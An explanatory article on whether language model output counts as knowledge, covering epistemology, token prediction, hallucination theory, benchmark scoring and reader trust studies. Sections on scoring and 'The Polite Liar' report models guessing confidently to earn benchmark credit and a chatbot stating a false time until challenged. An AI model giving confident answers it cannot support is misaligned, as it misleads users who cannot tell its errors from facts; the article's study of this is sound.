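# Whether fluent but inaccurate language model output counts as knowledge

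## What is knowledge, and what does a language model do when it states a fact?

Whether a language model's output can count as knowledge is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and how people acquire it. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. GPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known families. People now ask these programs factual questions they once looked up in reference books, and the programs answer in fluent, confident prose whether or not the answers are true. Beisbart observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this raises the questions of whether people can claim to know things based on AI output and whether an AI system could itself know things.

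Suppose someone asks a model the same question twice, and it answers first that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then that it is Sydney. Both answers are grammatical and equally confident in tone, but only the first is true. A leading model of 2026 would rarely make this mistake, though small models do. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a transcript in which a seven-billion-parameter model tries to work out where the Sydney Opera House is. It calls Sydney "the capital" and wrongly concludes that the building is in Petersham.

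The "Sydney" answer is plainly not knowledge, but the "Canberra" answer is harder to judge because a sentence can be true without expressing something that anyone or anything knows.

### Knowing that and knowing how

The word "know" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* distinguishes acquaintance (knowing one's mother), knowledge of facts (knowing that Turin is in Italy) and knowing how to do something, such as swim or play the piano. Philosophers call knowledge of facts propositional knowledge, because what the person knows is a proposition, something that is true or false.

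Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that know-how is separate from knowledge of facts. Many agreed, because someone can know the relevant fact and still lack the skill. For example, a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this but would still sink. Intellectualists reply that know-how is knowledge of facts, but grasped in a practical way that the beginner lacks.

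The dispute is still open, but the distinction between know-how and knowing-that is useful either way. A model's command of English, if it is knowledge at all, looks like know-how. Knowing the capital of Australia is knowing-that, and fluent English is poor evidence that a model has this kind of knowledge.

### Truth, belief and justification

Much modern writing on propositional knowledge starts from a three-part definition. In the form that Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set out in order to attack it, a person, S, knows a proposition, p, exactly when three conditions are met:

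1. p is true;
2. S believes p; and
3. S has justification for this belief.

Philosophers often call this the traditional definition, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the people who spelled it out were mainly its twentieth-century critics. Most of these critics still regard each of the three parts as necessary for knowledge but deny that the three together are enough.

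Knowledge requires truth. Nobody knows that 84 is a prime number, however sure they feel, because it isn't one. This requirement makes "know" a factive verb. A few philosophers have challenged this, but most treat apparent exceptions, such as fans who "knew" their team would lose just before it won, as exaggeration. Truth here depends on how things are, not on what anyone can prove, so a tossed coin has landed heads or tails even if nobody checks it.

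The belief condition excludes from knowledge any truth that a person has never accepted. Belief here is closer to having settled the question than to thinking an answer likely. Colin Radford raised the best-known objection to this condition in 1966. In his example, Albert takes a history quiz and thinks he is guessing when he says Elizabeth I died in 1603. He gets this and most of the other questions right because he once learned the material and still remembers it. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert believes it tacitly, or that he is too unsure to know it.

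Knowledge is said to require justification because a true belief can be a lucky guess. If William feels certain, for no reason, that a tossed coin will land tails, and it does, he still did not know that it would. Plato's example was a jury that a clever lawyer talks into a verdict that happens to be correct. A belief can be justified in this sense even if nobody has produced an argument for it. Most people know that five plus five is ten, for example, but would struggle to defend it. The belief does need support, and philosophers disagree about what counts as support. Internalists count only what is inside the person's mind, chiefly the evidence the person has. Externalists also count facts outside it, such as how often that way of forming beliefs leads to the truth.

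Some philosophers also recognise a weaker, everyday sense of "know" that requires only true belief. In John Hawthorne's example, a teacher who wants to count the students who know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may count those who answer "Vienna", without asking how they came to believe it. Tests of language models score answers in much the same way. Most philosophers who accept the weaker sense still focus on the stronger one.

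### Gettier's case and the accounts that followed

Gettier's three-page paper rests on two stories. In the second, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has always driven one and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and forms the belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. He is justified in believing this because it follows logically from his justified belief that Jones owns a Ford. But Jones has sold his Ford and is driving a rented car, while Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and justified, but it is not knowledge.

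Gettier explicitly assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from a justified belief. Nearly all epistemologists accept his conclusion. The pattern is older than his 1963 paper. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot and finds real water under a rock. Since Gettier, the problem has been to say what separates knowledge from a belief that is true by luck.

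Reliabilism judges whether a belief is knowledge by the process that produced it. On a simple version, S knows that p when p is true, S believes it, and the belief came from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the classic defence of reliabilism as a theory of justification in 1979. Fred Dretske thought the approach made better room for knowledge in animals, which cannot cite evidence, and this helps explain why people also apply it to machines. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in 99 runs out of 100 has a reliable process for that question, while one that does so in only 60 hardly does. Critics object that even a reliable process can produce a true belief by luck.

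Ernest Sosa proposed a safety condition in 1999. A person's belief that p is safe, roughly, if they could not easily have believed p falsely. Canberra could not easily have failed to be Australia's capital, so the belief that it is the capital passes almost automatically. But if safety concerns any belief the same method might have produced, the model's answer looks unsafe, because the same question a moment later might have produced "Sydney".

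Virtue accounts hold that a belief is knowledge only if its truth is the knower's own achievement. Sosa gives the example of an archer whose skilful shot hits the target by luck, because one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back. For Sosa, knowledge is belief that is true through the believer's ability. Smith's belief was true because of where Brown happened to be, so it was not knowledge. Linda Zagzebski also considers character, requiring that the belief come from good intellectual motives, such as caring about the truth, and not only from sharp eyesight or a good memory.

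Timothy Williamson concluded, more radically, that knowledge cannot be analysed into parts. Zagzebski had already given a recipe that suggests why attempts to find the missing condition kept failing. For any proposed extra condition that does not itself guarantee truth, one can find a justified false belief that meets it, then change the story so that the belief is true by accident. The result is a new Gettier case. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson put "knowledge first" and used it to explain other things. He holds, for instance, that a person's evidence is just what the person knows. He still accepts that knowing that p entails that p is true and that one believes it with justification, but he denies that some further condition can be added to these to make knowledge, just as being red entails being coloured although no further ingredient turns "coloured" into "red".

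### How a model arrives at "Canberra"

A language model answers a question by doing calculations on tokens. A typical model has a fixed vocabulary of between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training. The program turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adjusts those numbers based on the other tokens, so "bank" after "river" ends up with different values from "bank" in a sentence about deposits. The last layer uses the result to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation until it picks a token that marks the end.

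The probabilities come from training, and the first and longest stage of that is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text. Dolma, an openly published example, contains three trillion tokens, 85.3 per cent of them from an archive of web pages called Common Crawl. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is

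loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token).

If the text reads "the capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. If the model gave it 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that govern its calculations, to reduce the loss. Nobody has to label sentences true or false, which makes training on this scale affordable. But this also means the model is trained to match the text whether or not the text is true, so a web page that wrongly names Sydney as the capital makes the model give "Sydney" a higher probability.

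Pretraining alone yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about Australia, it might well continue with another quiz question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example requests paired with good responses; OpenAI used about 13,000 of these pairs for InstructGPT, an early assistant. People then rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

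This greatly changes what the model tends to write. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But people's preference for an answer doesn't make it true. Türkoğlu (2026) makes this point to engineers in *Large Language Models*, citing several results from other people's experiments. In tasks where the model had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT still added unsupported information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. In another experiment, training on selected conversations raised a model's conversation score but barely changed its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

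### Why the same question gets different answers

The model's calculation produces a list of token probabilities, and most systems then choose a token by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature adjusts the weights. If p is a token's original probability and τ is the temperature, the draw uses p raised to the power 1/τ, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. If the only candidates are "Canberra" at 0.8 and "Sydney" at 0.2, the same model produces "Sydney" in one run in five at a temperature of 1, one in seventeen at 0.5, and one in three at 2.

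At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time, but in practice the answer may vary. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A busy server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to work at Thinking Machines Lab and stresses that rounding is only half of it, because each batch may give repeatable results but a user cannot control which batch a question lands in. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the tiny rounding differences change the chosen token when the top two candidates score almost the same.

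*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this numerical variation across several models and types of chip. It hardly affected tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but had a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.999 will therefore give the same answer under almost any settings. An answer that varies is a sign that the probability was already split among alternatives.

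Each choice also becomes part of the text that shapes the next one. This matters most for models that produce thinking, which is intermediate text before the final answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints several responses to a question asking for the capital of Greece. Some go straight to Athens. Another names Athens early on, then raises the possibility of a different capital and ends up with Thessaloniki. Errors can also follow a correct start. In an example from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a very small model correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, then adds in the same tone that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. Canberra is actually a mid-sized city, well inland, in the south-east.

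### The sentence, the stored fact and the knower

Three things here might be called knowledge. One is the sentence the model produces. It can be true or false, and a reader may learn something from it, but like a line on a printed page, it does not know anything.

"Knowledge" can also refer to a fact stored in the model's parameters, or to its encoding. Training sets the parameters to numbers that make "Canberra" a likely continuation after certain words, rather than storing a list of capitals. The same parameters can produce "Canberra" in one run and "Sydney" in another, so whatever they encode about Australia is the same in both. A single answer therefore cannot show whether the fact is encoded, since a model that encodes it can still give a false answer, and a random draw among several cities will sometimes be correct.

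The third candidate is a state of the system as a knower, which would believe that Canberra is the capital and meet whatever other conditions knowledge requires. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes the best-known case for separating this from the other two. Shanahan allows that a model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does, and people who say that Wikipedia knew something don't mean it literally. In his view, the bare model captures which words tend to follow which. The fact that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from the fact that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme. A model can encode that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that could be known.

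Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the whole system around it, which includes hidden instructions, search tools and perhaps cameras. He argues that ascribing beliefs to the bare model is a category mistake. He accepts that it makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but he thought the simple question-answering programs of 2022 had none, because they couldn't check their words against the world and revise them. He left open whether richer systems have beliefs, and many current assistants do search the web before they answer.

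Much of the disagreement about whether models know things comes from failing to distinguish between producing true sentences, storing a fact, and being a knower. An engineer who says that a model knows the capital of Australia often means that its parameters encode it. A philosopher who denies that the model knows it often means that the model isn't a believer. Both can be right. They disagree only if one of them argues from one level to the next, such as from a long run of true sentences to a stored fact, or from a stored fact to a knower.

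## Why do language models write fluent falsehoods, and why do readers believe them?

A language model can be fluent but inaccurate because it learns language and facts from different kinds of evidence. Every page of the training text follows rules of spelling and grammar, so the model is trained on millions of examples of each rule and can apply it to new sentences, but no rule connects a person with a birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, explains that errors with closing brackets disappear as models grow, but that patterns alone cannot predict a pet's birthday.

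Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the technical argument behind that summary in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each answer was a real date in the requested format, but all three were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. A fluent false statement like these, presented as fact, is called a hallucination.

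### Why true training text still leads to false output

One obvious cause is false training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, one without post-training, should produce errors even if every training sentence is true.

The proof compares writing with sorting texts into valid and invalid. Half the texts to be sorted are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to sort this way, because it assigns a probability to every text, and a text can be labeled valid when its probability is above some threshold. A model that wrote only valid text while still matching the training text would have to be good at sorting, so error-free writing must be hard wherever sorting is hard.

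The exact result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- err is the probability that a text the model generates contains an error;
- err_iiv is the share of the sorting task that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid");
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible texts, and the threshold for sorting is 1/|E|;
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text that those same texts make up.

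The factor of two comes from the two ways of sorting wrongly. An error that the model rates above the threshold makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Now suppose the valid texts that the model rates below the threshold make up 30 per cent of real text, and so 15 per cent of the sorting task. If δ is small, about 30 per cent of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Valid texts can make up very little of that 30 per cent, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

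For example, suppose a model only states the birthdays of 1,000 equally common people. It has learned 500 of the dates, and for the other 500 people it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days. It sorts dates for the first 500 people perfectly but rejects every date for the others, including the right ones, so it gets a quarter of the sorting task wrong. With 364 wrong dates for each right one and a δ of zero, the bound is 2 × 0.25 − 1/364, or 49.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 49.9 per cent rather than 50, because it occasionally guesses the right date.

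The model could avoid all these errors by repeating only the 500 birthdays it has learned. But those birthdays make up half of the real text and would make up all of the model's output, so δ would be 0.5 and the bound would fall below zero. Pretraining pushes models away from this solution. If a model gives too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities lowers the loss, so training tends to shrink δ. In OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

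The theorem therefore does not show that hallucination is inevitable, although several writers have claimed that it does. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would be poor at modeling ordinary text, which is what pretraining trains a model to do.

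### Facts that appear only once

The theory gives a rough minimum for how often a base model will hallucinate about facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*.

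The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If a fifth of the entries in a sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of further entries will be new. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many other facts are missing from it, and a calibrated base model will fill those gaps with plausible guesses. The facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

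The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by N. min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, a billion examples and a δ of zero, the bound is about 19 per cent. With only a million examples, the third term subtracts almost 12 percentage points, so the simple rule works only for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can do about as well as the bound allows.

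This theorem does not explain why a model would name Sydney as Australia's capital. Capitals appear repeatedly in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound implies nothing about them. When a small model gets a capital wrong, the cause must be something else, such as false training text, an unusual question or a model poorly suited to the task.

Some errors occur because a model is poorly suited to a task, such as counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. The correct answer is one, but the model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning before its answer, spelled out the word and got the correct count.

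The theory explains invented references to books and articles less well. Publishers, libraries and authors' web pages repeat real ones, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing others. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That explanation is plausible, but the singleton bound did not predict these errors.

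In a study published in 2026, Miao and Kearns later tested how hallucination varies with calibration and the share of facts that appear once. Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely support the predicted relationship.

*Innovation* (2026) observes that the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 does not define truth by meaning. A statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the collection from which the training documents come. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version lets the user of the theorem decide which texts are errors, so errors can be actual falsehoods. But the proof works equally well for any other division of texts into two sets. It explains why a model produces untrue sentences without assuming that the model represents truth.

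### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare models, discourages this. A right answer typically scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.2, compared with 0 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

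A penalty changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75 per cent confidence. The 20 per cent guess now has an expected score of −2.2, while an answer with an 80 per cent chance has one of 0.2. India's JEE entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind.

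Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade responses on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair response with factual errors should get 5 or 6, and one that does not help the user should get 3 or 4. An abstention would probably get 3 or 4.

Researchers gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first ran it without mentioning the scoring, then told the models to make a best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

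| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was right on 43 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with 21 per cent for o4-mini. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave about 6 more right answers per hundred questions and about 56 more wrong ones. The two models differed mainly in how readily they answered, and a single accuracy score does not separate this from how many facts they can recall.

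The researchers then tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 per cent for Grok 4. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would therefore reject the remedy. When the researchers stated the scoring in each question and applied a penalty of 1, the remedy raised every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro's rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

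Stating a penalty did not eliminate overconfidence, however. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful remedy look harmful, but it does not measure how much hallucination in current models results from developers pursuing such scores. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people using models in everyday life rarely say how confident an answer should be.

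A model that can search the web needs to guess less often, but the usual scoring still rewards it for guessing when the search finds nothing.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) traces overconfidence to a different part of post-training, in which people rank alternative responses. DeVilling argues that raters prefer complete, confident answers to admissions of ignorance, and that models learn to give such answers. In one example, a chatbot without a clock says that it is 3:47 pm in Tokyo, and only admits that it cannot tell the time after the user challenges it. DeVilling relies on earlier research and a few such exchanges, not a new experiment. The two explanations are compatible, since developers use both human ratings and benchmark scores, but neither work measures which matters more.

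### Removing facts while keeping language

If language and facts depend on different evidence, it should be possible to train a model that has one without the other. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by using a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other things in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each placeholder stood for the same name only within a single document, so a model could follow who did what in an article but could not connect any of it with a real person. The program left numbers and dates in place and missed between 10 and 13 per cent of names.

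For each of these "knowledgeless" models, the researchers trained a standard model with the same design and settings on the original text. The largest models had three billion parameters, and the largest training text was 20 billion tokens, less than a hundredth the size of Dolma. Because such lightly trained models do poorly on tests, the researchers trained every model further on practice questions for each benchmark.

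The knowledgeless model had almost no factual recall, the ability to answer from its parameters without search or a supplied text. In the three-billion-parameter pair, the standard model answered 40.3 per cent of the questions in LAMA, a test of simple facts, and the knowledgeless model answered 3.8 per cent. On SQuAD, a reading test given here without its passages, the standard model scored 39.7 per cent and the knowledgeless model 1.9 per cent. When the researchers supplied the relevant text, the knowledgeless model scored slightly higher than the standard one, with 49.8 per cent against 46.8 on LAMA and 53.9 against 50.5 on SQuAD.

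Knowledgeless models also kept their general language ability. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, a version with one billion parameters averaged 65.8 per cent and its twin 64.4. The knowledgeless model did better on five of the seven tasks and worse on two, falling furthest behind on a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

The effect also grew as the researchers replaced more names. They trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after replacing none, half, three-quarters or all of the names the program had found. Recall fell from 34.1 per cent to 20.9, 9.0 and 2.9, while the average score on questions with a supplied text rose from 43.1 per cent to 44.5, 47.3 and 48.1. Swapping names for other random names, or blanking out random words, produced much smaller gains on questions with retrieved text, so the improvement does not come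 merely from making the training text harder.

Cohen and colleagues list the same 2.9 per cent recall for questions that keep their real names, which suggests that the facts really are missing from the model. Questions with placeholders could not show this on their own, because nobody could say where PERSON184 was born. Facts were much harder to remove once a model had learned them. When the researchers continued pretraining a standard model on text with placeholders, recall fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 per cent.

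Pretraining loss did not show that the knowledgeless model had retained its language ability. At 10 billion tokens, its training loss was 2.14, compared with 0.82 for the counterpart trained without placeholders. Much of that gap comes from the placeholders, since "Barack Obama was born in" is far easier to continue than "PERSON74 was born in". A low loss therefore reflects both language ability and stored facts.

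The word "knowledgeless" is an exaggeration. A sentence about how iron rusts would have stayed in the training text because it contains no names, and the researchers accept that models may also learn facts about people from descriptions such as "the 44th President". Most of the tests required short answers or choices, so they are better evidence about reading than about fluent writing. The models were also tiny by current standards. Within those limits, the experiment shows that a model can process language competently with hardly any stored facts about the people and places mentioned, so competent language is weak evidence that a model has such facts.

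Removing the facts also made the models rely more on the text they were given. The researchers tested them on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and supplied Wikipedia passages that a search program had found for each question. A knowledgeless model scored 44.9, compared with 35.7 for its ordinary counterpart, and abstained on 19 per cent of questions, compared with 11 per cent. Some hallucination in ordinary models may therefore come from stored associations that compete with the supplied text.

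### Why readers trust a fluent answer

Even a model with well-calibrated probabilities can mislead people, because they see only its words, not the probabilities. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70 per cent confidence and gets exactly 35 right, so its calibration is perfect. But if every response reads "The answer is X", a reader can't tell from the wording which 15 to doubt.

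Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how far readers misjudge the accuracy of model answers. They recruited 301 English speakers in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated the models' confidence from token probabilities and did not show it to participants. They chose questions across the whole range of confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

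In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' normal explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they greatly overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time, so they contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not include.

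The second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare answer. The Bayes factor was 25 for the first comparison, meaning that the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it made none, and over 100 for the second. But longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare answers, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 was moderate evidence that there was no real difference.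 Longer explanations also contain more content, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

Participants had little else to judge by, since most lacked expertise in the subjects and the researchers told those answering trivia questions not to look anything up. After reading the model's answers to the multiple-choice questions, people chose the same answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent. A specialist, or anyone who checked a reference book, might do much better.

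Readers rated an answer as least likely to be correct when the model wrote "I am not sure", more likely when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and most likely when it wrote "I am sure". To simulate a more candid model, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings from cases where the wording matched the model's calculated confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the questions did not improve.

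The models in this experiment are now several generations old, so its figures for model accuracy are out of date. The findings about readers depend less on the model, and a separate experiment had broadly similar results. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people tended to trust a model's response whatever type of explanation came with it. When they could compare several responses, they trusted those with explanations more, but false explanations reduced their trust. Someone who asks one model a single question has no other response to compare.

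## How is a new model shown to read and write better than the last?

The tests developers use to compare how well language models read and write have changed almost completely since 2019, because the models became too good for the older ones. Early tests measured whether a model could answer simple questions about a short passage and whether its prose could pass for a person's. Current tests involve hundreds of pages of documents, or a choice between two finished pieces of work.

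### What the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers measured

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They tested its reading comprehension on CoQA, a set of documents paired with conversations about them. They gave GPT-2 a document, the conversation so far and a new question, and treated the text it produced next as its answer.

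CoQA scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. Precision, P, is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. The score, called F1, combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "Mark Twain" and the model writes "Mark Twain in 1876", P is 0.5 and R is 1, so F1 is 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100. The answer "Mark Smith" would score 50 despite naming the wrong man.

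GPT-2 scored 55 on the CoQA reading test, compared with 89 for people. Without training on any CoQA questions, it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 of them. But Radford and colleagues noticed that it often took shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document. The much larger GPT-3 scored 81.5 on the same test in 2020, and 85 when its input included some worked examples.

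GPT-2 was much worse at summarising news articles. On a measure of word overlap with human summaries, it averaged 21.4, barely above the 21.0 scored by a program that picked three sentences at random. Its summaries looked right but got details wrong, such as how many cars had crashed.

To show how well their model wrote, Radford and colleagues mostly printed samples, including a news story about talking unicorns. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, added a measurement. The researchers gave models of several sizes the titles and subtitles of real news articles, and had each model write articles of about 200 words. GPT-3 also saw three earlier news articles as examples. People then tried to tell the generated articles from real ones, and their accuracy fell towards chance as the models got larger. For the largest model they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared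 with 50 per cent for guessing, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of such research.

*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes another experiment, which used stories and recipes as well as news. People identified GPT-2's texts 58 per cent of the time and GPT-3's 50 per cent.

A test like this cannot rank models once people can only guess. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people. The participants could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of any of the six models tested, including some with as few as seven billion parameters. Those who reported knowing more about the subject did better, and accuracy fell after about 30 texts as people tired.

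The test was also a poor measure of good writing. *Language Model Behavior* reports that people tend to take grammatical text with short words for human writing, although human text is less grammatical than model text and uses slightly longer words. An article also didn't have to be true to pass. GPT-3 made up its articles under real headlines, so a reader who mistook one for journalism was fooled by fluent but false text.

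### Reading hundreds of pages

Reading tests now use far longer texts. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-LCR (Long Context Reasoning). Its 100 questions draw on 234 company reports, legal documents, government consultations and other texts. The documents come in 30 sets of about 100,000 tokens, and a model receives a whole set with each question. It might have to compare financial figures across several companies' reports. The answer is never stated outright in one place, so a model can no longer find it by copying a likely name from the text.

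The question writers checked that three fairly weak models got the questions wrong. They had no access to the leading models, because choosing questions that one of those models failed would have been unfair to it. Human testers then answered 40 to 60 per cent correctly on their first attempt. Each question was answered correctly by at least one tester, and testers who saw the official answers mostly agreed with them.

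A second language model marks the answers. It receives the question, the official answer and the tested model's answer, and outputs "correct" or "incorrect", with no partial credit. This avoids the problem with "Mark Smith", though the second model can make mistakes.

At launch, OpenAI's o3 led with 69.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4 with 68 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 67. The lowest score was 14 per cent. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* listed Kimi K3 first with 88.7 per cent, then Step 5 Preview with 88.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3. The newer Kimi model scored 2.4 points lower than its predecessor, but that is a difference of fewer than three questions.

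The test changed between the scores of 69.3 and 88.7, so the 19-point rise is not a reliable measure of improvement. Version 1.1 corrected 16 of the 100 official answers and changed the instructions and the marker, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If all 16 old answers were plainly wrong, so that a model lost the mark whenever it read the documents correctly, then o3 earned its 69 marks on the other 84 questions. That is 82 per cent, which would make the real improvement about 6 points. Some corrections may have been minor, in which case the gain is larger. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two versions directly.

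Artificial Analysis dropped AA-LCR from its overall index in October 2026. The index still includes a reading test called GDP.pdf, whose 100 tasks are based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion on a list.

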